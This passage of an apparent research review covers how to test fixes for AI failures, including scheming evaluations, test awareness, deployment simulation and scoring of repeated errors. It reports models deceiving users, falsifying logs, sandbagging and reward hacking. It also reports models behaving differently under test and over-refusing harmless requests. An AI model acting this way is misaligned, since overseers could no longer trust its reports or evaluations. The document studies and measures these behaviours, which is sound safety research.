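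Chen and colleagues then used Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test. A judge scores the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. The trained models improved on almost all the failures, but by widely varying amounts. In three-turn audits, the score for prompt injection fell from 8.7 to 2.1, about 86% of the way to a perfect 1. The score for deception fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, or 28% of the way, although the best method in that run had closed 82% of the gap on the deception benchmarks. Scoring the worst behaviour is stricter than most benchmarks, which may explain part of the difference, but someone who saw only the benchmark result would still expect a much more honest model than the audit found.

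A model can appear safer simply by refusing more requests, so tests need to include harmless requests as near misses. In a separate experiment, agents tried to correct ten failures at once in a 32-billion-parameter model. The method with the highest safety score reached 48.0, but it made the model noticeably more likely to refuse harmless requests. The best method that passed the check for such refusals scored only 21.6.

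For comparison, the researchers asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety to propose training methods, allowing up to eight hours per idea. They proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. In all seven cases, the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, while the six human proposals closed an average of 20%.

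The comparison heavily favours the agents. They could revise their methods after seeing the scores, while the participants submitted an idea and never saw it run. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, some of which will have scored well by luck. The scores come from the benchmarks the agents were optimising, so they don't show whose methods generalise better. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They suggest that people could choose the tests and refine the methods that agents find.

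That division of labour depends on the tests being good. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that automated safety research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, which would create false confidence. Using a benchmark that a model can recognise as a test would be one such error. The experiments on larger models included a check for visible signs that the model recognised the audit, but the ten main experiments relied only on the benchmarks, hidden tests and audits. The small models in the main experiments may have been poor at recognising tests, though that is only a guess.

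### A rule against covert actions

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports a fix tested across an unusually wide range of scenarios. Scheming means pretending to share the developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. Because scheming is hard to observe, OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about written principles before acting. The main principle forbade covert actions and strategic deception.

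The tests consisted of 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. Researchers who had not made the training scenarios built the tests, using different methods and for different uses. This is a much stronger check than having one team write both, because a team tends to repeat its own habits of phrasing and plot.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
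| Deception in realistic ChatGPT conversations | 31.4% | 14.2% |

The training reduced o3's covert actions in the staged scenarios by about 97%, though a few serious ones remained. In the realistic conversations, which included cases where ChatGPT claimed to have finished a task that it hadn't, the training reduced deception by only 55%. The model still deceived the user in about one in seven of these conversations. OpenAI measured deception differently in them, so the two reductions aren't directly comparable.

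The models' awareness of being tested may account for part of the difference. The researchers edited the models' written reasoning and let them continue. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed remarks about being in a test, and rarer when they added them. The training had also made the models more aware of tests, so OpenAI says some of the improvement in the staged scenarios may not carry over to real use.

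The size of this effect seems to depend on the model and the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed, and some studies of open models have found that adding or removing such remarks hardly changes the answer. A model can recognise a test and still behave badly. In OpenAI's later work on o3, the model reasoned more about tests and grading as training went on in several scenarios where misbehaviour stayed common. So a high rate of test awareness is a reason to doubt a good result, but it doesn't prove that the fix has failed.

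### Measuring test awareness

The usual way to measure test awareness is to have another model search the written reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like a test". This gives only a lower bound, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from the UK AI Security Institute. Unprompted mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% of cases with Claude Opus 4.5 to 2.3% with its successor, Opus 4.6, which on its own would suggest that awareness had fallen. But when the institute asked the models afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%.

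Asking a model afterwards whether it suspected a test may prompt a suspicion it didn't have during the task. Researchers have also tried to detect test awareness from a model's internal activity. To check whether this works, Donnelly and colleagues needed another way to observe a model's awareness, so they trained the open model Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it believed it was in a test, and to leave any mention of tests out of its reasoning. They then tried to predict the sign from the model's internal activity before it appeared, but none of the three families of methods they tried was reliable.

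The trained model mostly recognised exam questions, which limits what this result can show about safety tests. Without extra instructions, it added the sign to 91% of its answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but to none on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The methods may work better on models not trained to hide their awareness, but testers can't yet rely on these methods to show that a fixed model hasn't recognised a test.

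When a model's reasoning doesn't mention tests, this is especially hard to interpret if its behaviour has improved at the same time. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) describes a scenario in which o3 could falsify a log to hide readings above a required limit. Late in its training for general capabilities, o3 did something of this kind in 95.2% of runs, and in 54.9% it reasoned about how outsiders might grade or monitor it. By release, after safety training, these rates had fallen to 0.7% and 2.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for the right reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about grading. Schoen and Nitishinskaya are still looking for a way to tell which happened.

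### Cases drawn from real use

Testers can't reliably tell whether a model has recognised a test, so it helps to use cases with few signs of being one. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each off after a user's message, and have a new model write the next reply. The new model showed signs of test awareness about as often as models do in actual use, and much less often than in traditional tests.

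OpenAI developed the method to predict how a new model will behave after release, but it also suits fixes. The company can run the model from before the fix and the model from after it on the same conversations, which gives a true baseline. For the assistant that lies about exchange rates, the results might look like this:

| Cases | Original model | Trained model, if the habit has gone | Trained model, if it only recognises tests better |
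|---|---|---|---|
| Staged tests | 18% | 2% | 2% |
| Continued real conversations | 20% | 2% | 20% |

The staged tests give the same result under both explanations, so the tester can tell them apart only by checking real conversations. If the rate of false claims in real conversations fell to 10%, some of the improvement would be real. The tester would then have to find out whether the remaining false claims had a different cause or the training had been too narrow.

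The estimates are useful but rough. Williams and colleagues compared predictions with what happened after several GPT-5 models were released. For types of prohibited content whose frequency changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, while testing with a set of deliberately difficult prompts gave the right direction in 7. The method's worst error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how tools behaved, and less from using older conversations.

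Rare behaviour is also hard to measure with this method. If a behaviour occurs in 35 of every 100,000 replies, a sample of 10,000 would contain three or four cases, too few to tell whether a fix had halved the rate. Developers still need staged scenarios for behaviour that is rare but very harmful, such as blackmailing an engineer, because few users put a chatbot in a position to do it. The method misses deception that develops over several turns because the new model writes only one reply.

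### Testing again after further training

Companies usually keep training a model after correcting it, and later training can undo a fix or make the old tests less informative. During part of o3's training for general capabilities, before any safety training, the share of safety tests in which it mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that in the open model OLMo-3, such remarks increased with training on example answers, decreased with training on preferences, and increased again with reinforcement learning. A measurement from one stage therefore can't replace a measurement of the finished model.

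Behaviour can also get worse. In another of o3's scenarios, the model learned that its developers would withhold it from use if it scored high. Between the late stage of capability training and release, misbehaviour such as deliberately scoring low rose from 1.7% to 10.8% of runs, and reasoning about grading and oversight rose from 23.5% to 54.5%. Both rates rose even though the same training had almost eliminated the falsified logs.

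A retest needs a comparison model that has had the same further training without the fix. Otherwise the tester can't tell whether a later change comes from the fix wearing off or from the new training. Kutasov and colleagues compared four versions of a small Claude model, one of which had not been trained on documents about the constitution. After the same reinforcement learning, the versions trained on those documents kept their advantage. But the researchers had chosen tasks that teach a model to avoid harm, the kind of training least likely to undo the fix. A harder retest would use the coding and other capability tasks that a company plans to train on next. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their fixes last through extensive training of this kind.

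## Scoring repeated failures of the same kind

Most benchmarks penalize a wrong answer equally whether the model is making that mistake for the first time or the tenth. A user who has already corrected an expenses assistant twice would probably consider the third mistake worse than the first. To score repeats separately, a tester first has to define what counts as a repeat, and researchers currently define it in quite different ways.

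### What existing measures count as a repeat

The simplest definition of a repeated failure is failing the same task again. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition to test a method called Self-Direction. After a failed run, the agent writes up to 24 short examples of what it should have done and trains a small set of added weights on them. It stores these weights and can load them if it later fails the same task or one with a similar description.

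The researchers gave an agent three more encounters with each of 185 tasks it had failed, with up to two attempts per encounter. For comparison, the same agent retried the tasks without any stored lessons.

| | Solved at the first encounter | Solved at the first two | Solved at all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrying without lessons | 42 (22.7%) | 22 (11.9%) | 18 (9.7%) |
| Self-Direction | 52 (28.1%) | 40 (21.6%) | 35 (18.9%) |

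Of the 52 repairs that Self-Direction made at the first encounter, 76.9% held at the second and 67.3% at the third, compared with 52.4% and 42.9% for plain retrying. These percentages leave out the tasks that stayed broken, and they compare two different sets of tasks. Counting all 185 tasks is fairer and still favors Self-Direction, with 35 lasting repairs against 18. Most of the difference comes from GAIA, one of the three benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, the difference is a single task, 7 against 6.

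This measure counts any failure on the same task as a repeat, whatever went wrong. Because each encounter allows two attempts, an agent can make its old mistake, succeed on the second try and still count as having avoided it. The measure includes only exact repeats of a task, so it can't detect failures on far variants. Kansal and colleagues separately tested stored lessons on new tasks. Lessons from easy GAIA questions raised accuracy on 86 harder ones from 40.7% to 51.2%, while a second attempt without lessons reached 43%. That is evidence of transfer, but the score covers whole tasks, so it doesn't show whether any particular mistake came back.

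*EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more specific measure, the error recurrence rate. The benchmark has 2,554 episodes set in simulated homes, in which a model reads a record of earlier events and then controls a robot. For example, the record might include a failed attempt to open a locked drawer, and the task might require the robot to use a different drawer. Each episode specifies in advance which actions would repeat an avoidable error, such as trying the locked drawer again. The rate is the share of episodes in which the robot takes at least one such action.

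In one of the benchmark's four task groups, the record shows earlier corrections that put a knife and a spoon in a drawer, and the robot must then put away a fork. Leaving the fork on the table counts as a recurrence. The fork task is a near variant because the object is new but the rule is the same and the setting is similar. The benchmark has no far variants, since all the episodes involve household objects.

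Other measures count the user's effort. The programming tasks that Zhou and colleagues used to test TellOnce come from a benchmark by Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), *SWE-Together*, in which a simulated user responds to the agent's work. Its correction count is

user correction = corrections + 0.2 × nudges,

where a nudge only hints that something may be wrong. Averages for seven models ranged from 1.38 per task for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.17 for MiniMax-2.7, and models that solved more tasks needed fewer corrections. *SEA-Eval* (2026) also counts user interventions and follows them across a sequence of tasks. If a user had to correct a far variant, either count would rise, but nothing would connect that correction to the earlier one. Three complaints about one habit count the same as three unrelated complaints.

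The narrowest definition of a repeated failure covers only the agent's next action. *MemArbiter* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents in a text-based household game repeated an action immediately after it had failed. Agents whose memory held only the most recent events did so after 80.8% of failures, compared with 26.7% for agents using the researchers' own memory system. This measure doesn't capture far variants, because even a reworded attempt at the same action may not count.

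Jiang, Vempaty and Jagmohan (2026) come closer to scoring recurrence by cause in *Second-Order Problem Solving for Recursive Self-Improvement in Formal Verification*. They studied AI systems that repeatedly edit a program for writing computer-checked proofs. In their main example, a proof fails because the program hasn't found a lemma it needs, so the system makes it retrieve 20 lemmas. This makes the text too long, so the system cuts the number to 15, and the needed lemma is lost again. The program misses it both times because it ranks that lemma too low. They count a recurrence when the diagnosed cause returns, even if the error message is different. Their method, which tests explanations before editing, reduced recurrence by 31.4 percentage points on one kind of proof task, compared with 7.3 points for ordinary trial and error.

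A measure of this kind could detect a far variant. But Jiang and colleagues audited causes found in recorded runs, which doesn't give other developers a fixed set of cases for testing a new model. Jiang and colleagues also report no margin of error for these figures. Guo and colleagues' security experiment had fixed tasks and a baseline, but it used the type of weakness as a stand-in for the cause. A benchmark would need a fixed set of cases and a checked cause for each.

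Existing task collections are poorly suited to finding repeated failures of the same kind. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) points out that the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 are only loosely related, whereas an agent's failures in actual use often involve the same tools, data and policies. A model that makes a mistake on one task in such a collection may never encounter another task where it could repeat that mistake.

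### Two models with ten failures each

Suppose a benchmark has 10 causes and 5 variants of each, 50 cases in all. Model A fails every variant of two causes and nothing else. Model B fails one variant of each cause. Three simple scores treat them very differently:

| Score | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | Tie |
| Causes passed in full | 8 | 0 | A |
| Repeats (failures after the first for each cause) | 8 | 0 | B |

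It is no accident that the last two scores have the same values. The number of repeats is the number of failures minus the number of causes with any failure, so

repeats = failures − (causes − causes passed in full).

With ten failures and ten causes, the two scores are always equal. Both measure how much a model's failures cluster, but clustering counts in a model's favor on one and against it on the other. A model that failed each case independently with a probability of 20% would average about 3.3 on both, so A's failures are far more clustered than chance would produce and B's are far more spread out.

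The number of causes passed in full helps a company decide what work to give an assistant. The company could use model A for eight of the ten kinds of task, but it could not fully rely on model B for any of them. Model A may also be easier to repair, because two good general fixes could remove all ten failures.

Counting repeats serves a different purpose, which is to test whether a model learns from correction. If someone corrected the models after each failure, model A made the same mistake eight more times after being corrected, while model B never repeated one. Without corrections, model A had nothing to learn from between failures, so its repeats are no reason to prefer B. A repeat penalty on an ordinary benchmark therefore penalises model A for having a consistent weakness.

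### A score for a benchmark that corrects the model

A benchmark could present the 50 cases one at a time and correct the model after every failure, using the same form of correction for every model. For the expenses assistant, it might be "You added euros to dollars. The total is 104 dollars." The model may keep whatever notes it likes. Its score is the average cost per case:

cost = (first failures + w × repeats) / cases

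The first failure from each cause adds a penalty of 1, and every later failure from that cause adds a penalty of w, where w is greater than 1. The score is the total penalty divided by the number of cases, because a model with more chances to fail will usually fail more often. Lower scores are better.

Some cases may give the assistant no chance to repeat the error. For example, if the exchange-rate service is down and the assistant never receives the amounts, it can't mix the units. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026), which measures how often agents recover after going off course, excludes tasks in which the agent never went off course rather than giving the agent a perfect score for them. A tester can likewise exclude cases that broke for outside reasons.

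A failed case should count once, however many wrong steps it contains, because a score that added up every wrong step would mostly measure the consequences of earlier errors. In the software tasks studied by *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), 40.4% of steps after a wrong step were also wrong, compared with 3.0% of steps after a correct one. Mistaken actions, as opposed to mistakes in reasoning or planning, made up 24% of first mistakes across the runs but 45% of all mistakes.

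Counting repeated failures of the same kind once also fits how failures affect the finished work, since one uncorrected mistake seems to be enough to spoil most tasks. Duan and colleagues found that agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from some and 20.6% when they recovered from none.

The choice of w can change which model ranks higher. Suppose a third model, C, fails three variants of each of two causes, six failures in total.

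| Weight of a repeat (w) | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.44 |

Model C makes four fewer mistakes than model B, yet it scores worse once a repeat counts more than twice as much as a first failure. That may be right for a user who gives up on an assistant that repeats an error after being corrected, but it would be wrong for a company that checks every total anyway and pays the same to fix each error. Since nobody can set the weight w for all users, the benchmark results should list first failures and repeats separately so that readers can apply their own weight.

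The order of the cases also affects the score, even when the model and the cases are the same. Suppose a model would fail every variant of the units problem without help. After a correction about euros, it writes a note about currencies, but after a correction about hours and minutes, it writes a general note about units. If a timesheet comes first, the model fails it and passes the other four cases, for a penalty of 1. If the currency cases come first, the model fails the first one, passes the next few, fails the timesheet and only then writes the general note. With w = 3, the penalty is 4.

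A model that first fails on the last variant also has no chance to repeat the failure. The tester should therefore use several random orders, give every model the same ones and average the results. The tester should also keep the number of unrelated tasks between two variants similar across the orders, because a short gap tests whether the model can use a recent correction, while a long one tests whether it retains the correction.

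### Low scores without learning

A model can avoid repeating an error by declining to answer. Suppose it gets the first variant of each cause wrong and declines the other 40 cases. If only wrong answers count as failures, it scores 10/50, or 0.20, the same as model B, which answered 40 cases correctly.

In EmbodiedMemory-Bench, a model that gets stuck early or issues invalid commands can avoid recurrences without remembering anything, because the benchmark counts a recurrence only when the simulator carries out the forbidden action. On the tasks where the record contains a failed action, InternVL3-8B had an error recurrence rate of 10.3%, lower than the 14.1% for Gemini-3-Flash, but it completed only 5.3% of those tasks, while Gemini completed 60.5%. On the tasks that require a learned rule, two models tied with a recurrence rate of 18.2%, although one completed 63.1% of the tasks and the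 other completed none. Liang and colleagues report success rates alongside recurrence rates, which would be badly misleading on their own.

The obvious remedy is to penalize a model for declining a task it should have done. If it loses one point for declining and w points for repeating the error, it maximizes its expected score by declining whenever its chance of repeating the error exceeds 1/w. That threshold is one third when w = 3 but only 10% when w = 10, so in the second case the model should decline even if it has an 85% chance of answering correctly. A very heavy penalty on repeats therefore encourages excessive caution, which is another reason to keep the weight modest.

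A correction can do harm outside the cases that it is meant to fix. The score needs two more charges to cover this, one for near misses and one for lost ability:

total cost = (first failures + w × repeats + declined cases) / cases + a × rise in near-miss errors + b × loss on unrelated tasks

Suppose the benchmark includes 20 near misses, such as the order for 12 notebooks at 4 dollars each. Model B gets one of them wrong before any correction and six wrong afterwards, because it now flags harmless sums. That is an increase of 5 in 20, or 0.25. Its score on unrelated tasks falls from 80% to 76%, a loss of 0.04. If a and b are both 1, these two harms raise its total from 0.20 to 0.49. Choosing a and b, like choosing w, means judging how much each kind of harm matters, so the parts should appear next to the total.

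A narrow definition of a repeat is also easy to game. In Gumaan's simulated office, 31% of a small model's failed calls were exact copies of a call that had already failed in the same run. Software can prevent all exact repeats by blocking the model from producing the same text again. The model can still make the same call with its arguments in another order, so Gumaan also counts repeats after converting each call to a standard form. Blocking the repeated text did not increase the number of tasks the model completed.

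A developer who knows the 50 cases can write a rule for each, so the tester needs variants the developer hasn't seen. If the developer can also choose how to group the cases, they might divide one broad cause into five narrow ones, so that four repeat failures would be counted as first failures.

### Subtracting the baseline

Even an accurate repeat rate needs a baseline. The tester gets one by running the same cases in the same order without corrections, and counting each failure after the first from the same cause as a repeat, even though nobody corrected the first. The model should still receive a neutral acknowledgement after each answer in this run, so that the two runs differ only in the content of the feedback.

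Here are three invented models and the share of later cases on which each repeats an error:

| Model | Without corrections | With corrections | Retention gain | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 33% |
| E | 20% | 5% | 15 points | 75% |
| F | 4% | 4% | 0 points | 0% |

Model F has the lowest repeat rate but has learned nothing from the corrections. It may well be the best choice for someone who just wants few errors. The question of who learns most is between D and E, and here the retention gain can mislead because a model that starts at 20% can't improve by more than 20 points. The relative reduction allows for this:

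relative reduction = (baseline incidence − recurrence rate) / baseline incidence

By this measure, the corrections removed three quarters of E's repeats but only a third of D's. The measure is worth adding whenever baselines differ widely, as in Guo and colleagues' experiment, where the baseline was twice as high for tasks in the same family as for tasks in another family.

The relative reduction is unreliable when the baseline error rate is low. If a model makes two errors in 40 cases without corrections and one with them, the reduction is 50%, but it depends on a single answer. *EmailBench* (2026) gives a similar warning about the rate at which agents' calls succeed right after a failed call. Models that seldom fail provide few cases for calculating this rate, and the rate doesn't show that the agent learned from the error. A report should therefore give the counts next to any percentage.

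Subtracting the baseline also lets a developer inflate the gain by making the uncorrected model worse, for example by giving it a poor prompt. An independent tester can prevent this by running both versions with everything except the corrections held constant. Publishing the baseline also helps, since readers will notice if it is much worse than the model's usual performance.

### How much 50 cases can show

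The five variants of one cause are not five independent pieces of evidence. If a model has no habit of checking units, it will probably fail most of the units cases together. The usual correction for this, which comes from survey statistics, is

effective cases = cases / (1 + (variants per cause − 1) × correlation)

The correlation is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between causes. With five variants per cause and a correlation of 0.5, the 50 cases carry about as much information as 17 independent ones, because 50/(1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 17. At a failure rate of 20%, this widens the margin of error from about ±11 percentage points to about ±19. Model A's failures come in complete sets of five, so its correlation is 1 and its 50 cases carry only as much information as 10 independent ones.

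Adding variants of the same causes hardly increases the number of effective cases. With 20 variants for each of the 10 causes, the benchmark would have 200 cases but only about 19 effective ones at the same correlation. With five variants for each of 40 causes, also 200 cases, it would have about 67 effective ones. Once each cause has enough variants to include near and far ones, a tester with a limited budget should generally look for more causes.

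Repeated runs reduce a different source of error, the randomness of the model's answers. In Kansal and colleagues' tests, the unmodified agent solved between 48.3% and 56.2% of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks in three runs under identical conditions. In SWE-Together, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 63% of runs but solved only 52% of the tasks in both of its two runs, so it succeeded once and failed once on about 22%. With a single run, the result on any of these tasks could look like a lesson that the model had learned or forgotten. Five runs of each sequence would reduce this noise considerably but would not increase the number of causes tested.

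Pairing makes the comparison more precise. For each case, the tester subtracts the failure rate with corrections from the failure rate without them, then averages these differences. A hard case is hard in both versions, so its difficulty largely cancels out.

Choosing the cases before the runs is better than selecting them by their results. Dong and colleagues compared responses to failure only on tasks where all three of their methods had failed at least once (29 of 134 tasks under the tighter memory limit). This keeps the tasks the same for every method, but it excludes any task on which at least one method never failed, and avoiding failure is part of what a good memory should do.

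The tester can then estimate the uncertainty by resampling causes. With 10 causes, the tester draws 10 at random, allowing the same cause to be drawn more than once, and keeps all the variants and runs that belong to each. The tester calculates the gain for this sample, repeats the process several thousand times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Resampling individual cases rather than causes can produce false confidence. Suppose a test covers ten causes with five variants each, and the corrections prevent failures in every variant of two causes but change nothing for the other eight, for a gain of 20 points. Resampling cases gives a range of about 10 to 32 points, which seems to show that corrections help. Resampling causes gives a range of 0 to 50 points. The corrections worked for two causes, but two out of ten is weak evidence about how often they would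 work for others.

### Deciding which failures belong together

All of these scores depend on someone deciding that two failures are of the same kind. A benchmark designer can decide this in advance by building the variants from a list of causes. EmbodiedMemory-Bench goes further and defines each forbidden action exactly, so that a program can recognise it. This makes scoring consistent, but a failed variant doesn't always have the intended cause. If the assistant adds 3 hours to 45 minutes and answers 48, it has mixed the units. If it answers 3.5 hours, it has probably made some other mistake. The tester should record the wrong answer that each cause would produce and treat other failures as separate first failures. Otherwise the score will penalise the model for repeating an error it made only once.

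For open-ended work, someone usually has to sort the failures afterwards, and it is easy to group them by appearance rather than by cause, a mistake model judges can also make. *AlphaDiana* (2026) sorts agents' errors into families but states that these describe observable signs, not root causes. Nguyen and colleagues used a similarity threshold at which 17 of their 142 failures each matched at least 20 later ones. A repeat penalty based on those matches would be very large even if few of the failures shared a cause.

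Defining the kinds of failure more broadly or narrowly can change how models rank, even if everyone agrees on which variants each model failed. The table applies the cost formula with w = 3 to models B and C from the earlier example. B fails one variant of each of the ten causes, and C fails three variants of each of two causes.

| How the 50 cases are grouped | Model B | Model C | Better model |
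|---|---|---|---|
| Every case is its own kind | 0.20 | 0.12 | C |
| 10 kinds of 5 cases | 0.20 | 0.28 | B |
| 5 kinds of 10 cases | 0.40 | 0.28 or 0.32 | C |
| All cases are one kind | 0.56 | 0.32 | C |

A model that mixes currencies once and units of time once has no repeats if these are separate causes, but one repeat if both count as failures to check units. With five kinds, Model C's penalty depends on whether its two weak causes fall into the same kind. Model B does better than C at only one of the four levels, where four of C's six failures count as repeats and none of B's do.

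The transfer test that Tian and colleagues used to sort a terminal agent's errors is a principled way to choose the level. The tester can partly apply it by giving a capable model the correction for one variant, written as a general rule, and checking whether the model then makes fewer errors on the others. If a correction about currencies never helps any model with boxes of pens, the two probably don't belong together for this purpose. But if the tester groups cases only by what today's models transfer, no model will appear to have learned too narrowly. The rule used for this check should therefore state the full cause, even if the models under test would never write such a rule.

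The tester should decide how to group the cases before running any model, and publish the result for every case so that others can regroup them. Two people should also sort the cases independently, and the report should give the scores under each person's grouping, one broader grouping and one narrower grouping. *AlphaDiana* gives a small example of this kind of reporting. Its main analysis leaves out 49 annotations that lacked references to their source, and adding them changes every overall error rate by less than 0.54 percentage points. For models B and C, the equivalent report would show that B's lead disappears under both the broader and the narrower grouping, so the benchmark gives no firm reason to prefer B.
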